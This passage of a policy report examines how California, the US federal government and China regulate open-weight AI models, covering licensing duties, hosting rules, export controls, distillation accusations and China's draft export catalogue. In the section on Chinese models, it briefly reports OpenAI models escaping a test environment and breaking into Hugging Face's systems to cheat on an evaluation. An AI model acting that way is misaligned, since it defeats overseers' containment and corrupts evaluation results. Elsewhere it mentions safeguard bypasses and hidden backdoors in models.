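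The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a developer to tell licensees about their duties when it licenses the system. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has made the system non-compliant, it has 72 hours to either end that licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, and must report back. If the licensee does neither, or doesn't reply, the developer reports it to the Attorney General. Developers do not have to monitor or investigate licensees.

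Suppose a company publishes an image model under Apache 2.0 and later reads that a start-up in Los Angeles sells an app based on it without labels. The company can keep the licence unchanged and send the notice. It has no duty to notify an anonymous person who uploads an unlabelled copy, because that licensee is not identifiable.

### Hosting sites

The hosting rule could affect those anonymous uploads. California's *AB 853*, a 2025 amendment to the AI Transparency Act, bars hosting platforms from "knowingly" offering a generative AI system that does not add the required labels. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers sites of any size that offer source code or weights for download. Hugging Face and GitHub fit this description, and a university's download page may too.

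SB 1000 did not change the hosting rule, but it removed the million-user limit for developers, so the rule could affect far more models. Until September, a site could assume that an obscure image model was exempt from labelling requirements. Now it has to consider how to respond when someone reports that a hobbyist's model produces unlabelled images.

The word "knowingly" keeps this rule from requiring sites to test every upload. An earlier California watermarking bill, as quoted in Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, had no such limit and would have barred sites from hosting any system that did not add "maximally indelible watermarks". The current rule works more like a complaint system, though it does not specify what evidence gives a site knowledge. A cautious site might require uploaders to confirm that their models comply, or remove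 any model that attracts a complaint.

The act's drafting leaves two other points uncertain. The first is whether hosting sites must reject text-only models, which add no labels because the act does not require any. A strict reading could require this, but the more natural reading is that the hosting rule covers only systems that need labels. The second is whether each day counts as a separate violation for hosting sites. They can face the $5,000 penalty, but the clause on daily violations names only developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices.

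### Age checks and the exemption for open-source software

California has given open-source developers a real exemption in a law that is not specifically about AI. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age when an account is set up and pass an age range to applications. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that this suits Apple or Microsoft, which control their systems and user accounts, much better than a volunteer-run version of Linux, which may have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed code to a larger product responsible for complying.

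Open-source organisations and developers objected, and legislators responded with AB 1856. The revised bill applies to complete consumer applications and operating systems, not to the software components inside them. Its definition of an operating-system provider also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own age-check legislation.

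The open-source exemption in California's AB 1856 may be too broad. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it covers any entity that distributes a qualifying open-source operating system or application. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows or Android. Legislators could avoid this by exempting the open-source product instead of the company that distributes it. The bill had passed the legislature but had not reached the governor by 31 August.

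Slater argues that "obligations should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control", not that open source should have a blanket exemption. Companies would still be responsible for the products and accounts they run. The final licence clause in SB 1000 largely follows this principle, because a developer has to act only on what it knows about someone it can identify. Removing the million-user limit follows it less well, since a hobbyist has no more control over other people's copies than a large company does and has far less money for legal advice. Slater also warns that open-source communities need technical and legal expertise to get bills corrected. Many of the small developers whom SB 1000 newly covers cannot supply this expertise as GitHub and Mozilla can.

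### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, but it does not repeal or suspend any of them. According to Baker Botts, the order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also directed the Commerce Department to make about $21 billion in remaining broadband funding available only to states that do not keep such laws. The order required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

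The task force began work in January 2026 but had filed no lawsuits by early March. The order names only Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by high-risk systems and does not specifically regulate publishing weights. A federal magistrate judge froze enforcement of that act in April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported in mid-2026 that the administration could also challenge California's labelling law. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 1000 in September as part of a larger package of AI bills, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

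The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to the laws described here. A safety report does not change what a model produces, and a label saying that AI made an image does not make the image less truthful. The order's argument that some forced disclosures violate free speech is a more serious threat, since SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Transparency Act all depend on disclosure. But the administration would have to persuade a court, and Rubin, Gass and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins expect the effort to face legal hurdles. Baker Botts advises companies to keep complying with state laws in force unless a court blocks them.

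Congress could override state laws more directly, but it had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, which would prevent states from adding some duties for frontier developers, was still pending. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's usual reporting deadline of 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days, so it could meet that condition. The bill would probably leave California's labelling and hosting duties in place, because its limits on state safety rules cover catastrophic risk, while those duties concern the origin of images, video and audio.

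## American export controls and the question of Chinese open models

The Commerce Department can also restrict AI models through export controls, even if Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act or any other new law. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial items with possible military uses. A company may need a licence to send such an item abroad, or to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States.

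In June 2026 the department used these powers against two closed American models. A month later, officials were threatening Chinese companies that publish their weights. Published weights have generally stayed outside the regulations, which do not cover information that is already public.

### Why published weights fall outside the regulations

The exclusion is in section 734.7 of the regulations (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026). Unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include making it available through public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face therefore ordinarily needs no export licence, even though people in China, Russia or Iran can download them. Licensing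 involves checking who will receive an item, which serves no purpose when anyone can get it.

The exclusion depends on how the developer releases the model. Weights shared only with selected partners do not count as published, and weights may not count either if the licence forbids users from redistributing them.

Under two exceptions in Section 734.7, some encryption software remains controlled after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm. The firearm exception is the closer comparison for model weights. Someone who wanted to control dangerous weights could argue that they are more like a file that is ready to produce a weapon than like general information about weapons. BIS could try to add a third exception by amending the regulation, but the amendment would face free-speech objections and could not retrieve copies already in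 circulation.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration created the first export control on model weights in January 2025, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The "diffusion rule" mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. By default, BIS would refuse licences for most of the world. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could move weights to many places without a licence if they met security conditions.

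The rule did not apply to open weights. BIS gave several reasons:

- It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones.
- Open weights let small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and let small companies build specialised products such as translation tools.

BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Like the 2024 NTIA report, it left open the possibility of restrictions if the risks grew.

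A second exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they exceeded the compute threshold. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If that figure was 3 × 10^26, for example, a company would not have needed a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. If another developer then published a stronger model, the figure would rise and more closed models would be exempt. BIS reasoned that a hostile government would not bother to steal a closed model when it could download a better one. The EU's code of practice uses similar logic when it relaxes its security duties for weaker models.

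People could also fine-tune a published model privately and export the result, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the benchmark-matching figure, whichever was higher. In the example, 25% would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The limit applied only to versions kept private, since publishing one would put it outside the control again.

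This design made sense for preserving an American lead over rival countries, but it offered little protection if the best open model became dangerous, because the rule would then have controlled neither that model nor any weaker closed one. BIS also placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a closed model through an application or an API. It wanted them to benefit from the model while the weights stayed in secure data centres.

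In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned that the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese technology. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS, under its new leadership, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler replacement. The administration stopped enforcing the rule, so by 2026 no working export control covered any model weights.

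### The licence requirement for two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its closed models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

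According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

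The letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers two parts of this reasoning new. Commerce treated a model itself as a controlled item, whereas the diffusion rule had covered only weights, and it treated remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The bill is weaker evidence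 than the opinions, because legislators sometimes codify a power that an agency arguably already has. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict all foreigners.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Nearly three weeks after the first letter, the administration lifted the controls in return for additional safeguards (Cody 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Because the government withdrew it so quickly, a court may never decide whether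 access to a hosted model is an export.

For those weeks, a Canadian lawyer could not send a question to Fable 5 but could download any open-weight model and keep it. This difference comes more from the law than from a judgment about danger. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the regulations, and published weights are not. A closed model is also easier to control in practice, because one company can switch it off.

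In cyber capability, the leading open models were only months behind the most capable models, which were closed. The open models might soon have similar abilities, and the legal ground in section 744.22(b) would not cover them. This weakens the defence that the government was right to concentrate on the most capable models. It is unclear whether a company in Anthropic's position could escape such a letter by publishing its weights, because section 734.7 excludes information that is already public but does not address a company that publishes controlled information to avoid a licence.

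### The distillation accusations

The dispute over Chinese models intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July. A few days earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale through "a sophisticated internal platform" and called this covert theft of proprietary technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, read the statements as a coordinated signal that designations were coming.

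Critics of distillation object that the developer of a closed model pays for the original research, while a competitor gets part of the result for the price of querying the model. If the competitor then publishes the weights of its own model, American companies may lose customers to a free model that their models helped to train.

Commentators disagree about how much Kimi K3 owed to distillation. Uren cites Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain the model's performance. Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies that distillation would hurt. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought people overstated the effect of distillation, and expected it to matter less as training methods changed.

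Later reporting gives the accusers more support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, fell behind schedule on its GLM-5.5 model. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, distillation was saving Z.AI time, but that does not show that distillation accounts for most of a Chinese model's ability.

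### What a designation would do

Before Kimi K3, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July, officials also discussed limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American businesses from using Chinese models, according to an Axios report relayed in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). That article adds that a listing would effectively block Americans without a licence from accessing a company's technology.

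Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would probably have a limited effect on people who use Kimi K3. The list restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads the model from Hugging Face sends Moonshot nothing that needs a licence. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and software, and might require a licence for Americans who share technical information with its engineers. It could also deter cautious companies from using the model. Treasury sanctions can go further by prohibiting transactions, including payments for Moonshot's hosted service, but someone who already has a free copy and runs it at home does not need to deal with Moonshot.

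### The case for restricting Chinese models

Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, set out the wider case in a letter to Lutnick on 29 July. His main concern was dependence on Chinese models. He cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on them. He also noted that Airbnb's chatbot uses Qwen and that a coding agent from the software company Cursor uses Kimi. Large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the military.

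Cotton also warned of backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input can trigger. He argued that auditing gives only limited assurance against them, and cited research in which Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user was American. Running a model on one's own computers keeps confidential data away from China, but it does not solve either problem, because the flaws are in the downloaded weights.

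Cotton proposed strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a ban on all government contractors using Chinese models, and support for American open models. He did not ask for a general ban. He thought the contractor ban would also create demand for American alternatives, since companies that sell to the government would need them.

### The reply

Opponents point out that American companies have good reasons to choose Chinese open models. Uren says they are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware and are useful in cybersecurity. As an example, he cites an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company then ran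 GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company.

A general ban would also bind only people who obey American law. Companies in Europe and Asia could keep using cheap Chinese models, as could criminals, but American defenders would lose access to them. Uren accepts that people will remove the safeguards from increasingly powerful open models and misuse them, but a ban on American use would do little to prevent this.

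In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that Chinese models undergo the same mandatory testing he wants for American ones. This would catch dangerous abilities whatever the developer's nationality. It would work less well against the backdoors that worry Cotton, since a test may miss behaviour that only a secret input triggers. Restricting all open models would create a different problem. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models.

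The dependence argument is weaker for open weights than for a hosted service. A foreign company can cut off access to its servers overnight, but an American business that has downloaded Qwen or Kimi keeps a working copy. The business still depends on the Chinese developer, and on Beijing's permission, for better versions. A general ban would end that dependence, but businesses would lose the models before a good replacement exists. The case for a narrower ban on military and other sensitive uses is much stronger, because a backdoor there could do severe harm and the government can pay more for an alternative.

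### Measures adopted and measures only considered

By early December 2026, the measures that the government had adopted concerned its own use of Chinese models and Chinese companies' access to chips.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Defense Department ban on DeepSeek, for staff and contractors | In force, according to Cotton in July |
| Licences for advanced chips in certain overseas data centres | In force since 19 November |
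| Entity List: Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia | Adopted in November, over chip diversion |
| Entity List: DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies | A panel approved it, but the administration held off in June |
| Entity List or sanctions over distillation | Officials threatened both in July, with no listing by mid-October |
| General ban on Chinese open models | Under consideration in August, but not in force by mid-October |
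| Government-wide purchasing ban | In a House bill of October |
| Broader Defense Department ban | In the Senate's proposed defence bill |

In August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported a possible ban, to which Nvidia and other technology companies objected. As of mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found neither a broad commercial ban nor any Entity List action over distillation. The seven Entity List additions in November do not change this, because they were made over the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule does not allege that a diversion took place.

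The House bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. An American company that used Kimi inside an accounting program, for example, might be unable to sell the program to any federal agency. Zhou mentions exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

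Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). It also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. Without such a clause, a supplier could make a small change to Qwen and sell it under another name. But Qwen has so many derivatives that a contractor may not know where a model's weights or training text came from. The clause's effect would therefore depend largely on how the Defense Department interpreted "substantially" and what checks it expected from suppliers.

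Even these narrower proposals could affect the commercial market. A company that sells to both the government and private customers may remove Chinese models from all its products rather than maintain two versions.

### Where export controls could still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The measures of 2025 and 2026 suggest three candidates: unpublished weights, access to closed models, and the chips needed for training.

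A control on unpublished weights can stop a company from sending them to a foreign buyer, as the diffusion rule would have done. It has little effect on a Chinese company that trains its own model and wants to publish it. The United States could claim jurisdiction if the company used American chips, but it would struggle to enforce that claim in China.

Controls on access to closed models could limit distillation. So far, companies have imposed these controls themselves. Zhou describes the measures that Anthropic announced in October, which include restrictions on editing the conversation history, a system that detects bulk extraction, and charges for some malicious requests. Anthropic reported that the measures cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, that the detection system's false-positive rate was below 0.1%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of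 accounts. It also called on other American providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. A government rule could require every provider to adopt them, but if it treated access as an export, it would raise the same legal question as the June directive.

The US government has done most to control chips. The rule BIS announced on 16 November covers exports to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Data centres and exporters must check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. The aim is to stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to import.

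This could slow future open models even without a rule on weights. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power, and Z.AI might have to postpone GLM-5.5 until 2027. These forecasts came only a week after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies may find other suppliers or use their chips more efficiently. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

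## China's rules on releasing and exporting open models

Until 2026 China did little to regulate the publication of weights. Its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in China, and largely do not cover a laboratory that only posts weights. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls that would cover some open releases. The controls are still a draft, but companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

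### The 2023 rules on public services

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other agencies. Despite their name, the measures are binding. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with text, images, audio, video or other content. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. A draft from April 2023 did not include this exclusion.

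Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and uphold "core socialist values", which rules out content such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. Companies also count as providers if they let other companies' software use a model through an application programming interface (API).

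Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which ordinarily includes general chatbots. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, explained how to carry out the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and commercial violations, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The document was guidance, and the national standard that followed in 2025 is also formally voluntary, but a company that ignores such guidance will struggle to get its filing accepted.

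The Interim Measures probably do not apply to a Chinese laboratory that uploads a model's weights to a public website but offers no chatbot or API. The Measures define a service by the content it provides, and weights produce no content until somebody runs them. The regulator could still argue that a model anyone in China can download is itself a service.

If a company in Shanghai builds a tutoring app on those weights, the company is the provider. It is responsible for the app's output and may need to complete the assessment and filing, even though it did not train the model. Under TC260-003, such companies were to use only foundation models that had already been filed. A service that only calls a filed model can use a shorter local registration. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 filings, and local offices had registered another 105 services this way. A Chinese start-up therefore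 has a practical reason to choose a model whose developer has already filed it, although the Measures do not forbid publishing an unfiled one.

Separate binding rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, leave some doubt about whether they cover a laboratory that releases model weights. They require both the companies that run synthetic media services and the services' "technical supporters" to manage training data and review algorithms, among other duties. A laboratory that helps a face-swapping app use its weights could be a technical supporter, but the term is harder to apply to a developer that does not know the app exists.

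Most of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models also run public services in China, so the content rules indirectly affect the weights they publish. A developer may train a model to avoid forbidden political topics and then publish weights that avoid them too. People abroad can change this behavior by training the model further. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

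### Guidance and proposed laws

The standards committee has written more directly about open models in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is also guidance. The first version, from September 2024, warned that flaws in a foundation model can spread to models built on it. The second, a year later, discussed open-source models specifically and warned that criminals could use them to train harmful versions. Neither version requires a licence to publish weights.

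Legal scholars have proposed going further in developers' favour. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a Model AI Law, whose second version appeared in April 2024. It would exempt anyone who gives away an open-source component from liability if they clearly explain its functions and risks. Anyone who gives away a complete open-source AI system could have their liability reduced or removed if they show that they had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken safety measures. A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft in March 2024 that also favoured lighter liability for open-source developers.

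The condition in the Model AI Law is easier for Alibaba to meet than for a student, who is unlikely to have a compliance system. But the proposal gives developers a reason to test a model before release, unlike the EU's exemption from documentation. Both texts are academic proposals, not government bills, and a Chinese court could not apply either.

### The official case for openness

Chinese leaders present AI as a public good that all countries should share. Xi Jinping repeated this at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and called for more open-source development. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as the conference's main institutional result. It has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and its purpose is to help countries in the Global South build AI infrastructure and skills. Open weights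 suit that purpose because a government with little money can run and adapt a model it could not afford to train.

The policy also serves Chinese companies. Uren cites Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.AI, who said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use the company's models. Foreign businesses can run open models without sending data to China. In Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying describes two companies that use Chinese models. Siemens is building Qwen into its industrial software, and the software company Lindy saw its running costs fall by about 95% after it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4.

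Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet built, according to *China* (2026), a briefing from the risk consultancy AKE. The modified MIT licence of Moonshot's earlier K2 model does not automatically apply to K3. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a test of web programming, but Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed models. American officials responded by alleging distillation and threatening sanctions.

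### From the July talks to the October draft

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials were also considering making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* adds that the commerce ministry led the talks, and that the options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been decided. At the Shanghai conference, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

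China had two plausible reasons to change its policy. The first was security. RANE describes Z.AI's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, and Uren doubted that the Chinese government would long tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards on the public internet. The second was economic and strategic, because Chinese models that nearly matched the best American ones had become worth keeping from rivals.

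On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing) and 17 are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

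The draft would prohibit exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both categories come from China's Data Security Law. Core data are the more sensitive and cover matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists a ban on exporting agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

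Other entries in the draft are defined by what the technology can do. They would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) interprets the draft as targeting the highest-ranked models. On that reading, a successor to Kimi K3 would be an obvious candidate for control.

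How much control the ministry would have over a listed technology depends on how it leaves the country. A commerce ministry spokesperson set out the main cases in an interview that ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces in full:

| How the technology or model goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, website, app or online software | Not a technology export |
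| A company puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not a technology export |
| A developer releases restricted technology as open source | Export, with automatic licensing |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export, which may qualify for automatic licensing |
| A company installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad, such as on a customer's servers | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
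| The technology is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The ministry describes automatic licensing as close to "export on reporting". This is a large concession, because China's ordinary rules give the authorities 30 working days to review an application to export restricted technology, and require the exporter to get a further licence after signing a contract.

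The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. Officials had discussed limiting foreigners' access to the best models, but the draft does not restrict online access. They had also asked companies whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced Chinese-designed chips, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft instead offers automatic licensing to Chinese companies that have chips made abroad.

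China's approach is also almost the opposite of the American directive of June, which restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models. China would not restrict hosted use and would treat the transfer of the model as the export. This fits the usual meaning of "export" better, since someone who types a question into a website does not receive the model. But it would not prevent distillation, because a foreign competitor could still collect a Chinese model's answers through its API.

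Moonshot would normally need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one German manufacturer's servers, but it would get a licence automatically if it released the same model openly to the whole world. The manufacturer could then download the public copy. This makes little sense as a way to keep technology from rivals, but more sense if the government values foreign adoption and mainly wants to know about important releases beforehand. The ministry could also withdraw automatic licensing later without designing a new system.

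### Does posting weights count as an export?

If Moonshot posted the weights of a restricted model on Hugging Face for the first time, the exemption for public technology may not cover the release. It applies to technology that has "already" entered the public domain, and the weights would still be private when the upload began. The spokesperson's statement is stronger evidence that such a release counts as an export, because it lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would receive automatic licensing. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise includes open-source releases among the "eligible AI exports".

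The better reading is therefore that posting restricted weights for the first time would count as an export and need a licence, which Moonshot should receive almost immediately. Once the weights are published, the exemption would cover copies that others download, host and pass on.

The export controls appear to cover at least some model weights. The ministry treats installing a restricted model abroad as a technology export, and the customer then receives essentially the weights and the software to run them. The exception for lightweight versions on users' devices would also be unnecessary if the controls never covered weights. Moonshot could object that weights are a product rather than a technology, since the spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. On this view, a trained model is like a solar panel, and the training method is like the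 factory's know-how.

Posting the model on a Chinese website first would probably not avoid the need for a licence. The ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and foreigners can download from a Chinese site too. A site limited to users in China would be a harder case, because once the weights were public there, someone else could copy them to Hugging Face and argue that the technology was already in the public domain.

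No licence, automatic or otherwise, can permit the export of a prohibited technology. The ban could become the most important limit on open releases, because general models can write and analyse code without being built as hacking tools. It affects few open models if "malicious code generation" means a specialised system, but it could stop a developer from publishing its best coding model if the term includes any general model that can write and alter malware on its own. The spokesperson said that most entries have specific technical criteria, which should narrow the ban, and that the great majority of AI technology would remain freely exportable. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that Z.AI's latest weights were available to download, so publishing the draft had not ended new open releases.

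### Registration before the final list

The registration duty has been in force since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list and, if it is, register before exporting it. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October.

The ministry's notice requires a company to register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, comes under foreign ownership or control, or is specifically asked to register by the ministry. The licensing provision is the relevant one for open weights. A licence such as MIT gives everyone permission to use the model, including people in other countries, so a cautious developer would register before posting a listed model. However, the form is poorly suited to such a release because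 it requires the exporter to state the recipient, destination and expected value of the export, and a free public download has no particular recipient or price.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. The report supports the view that officials treat open releases as exports. It also suggests that registration is closer to approval, although the notice refers only to submitting information. As ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not give the company its first access to foreign markets.

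Moonshot's wait before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November is weak evidence that registration slows releases, because the company had planned almost the same wait for Kimi K3 in July, when registration was not required.

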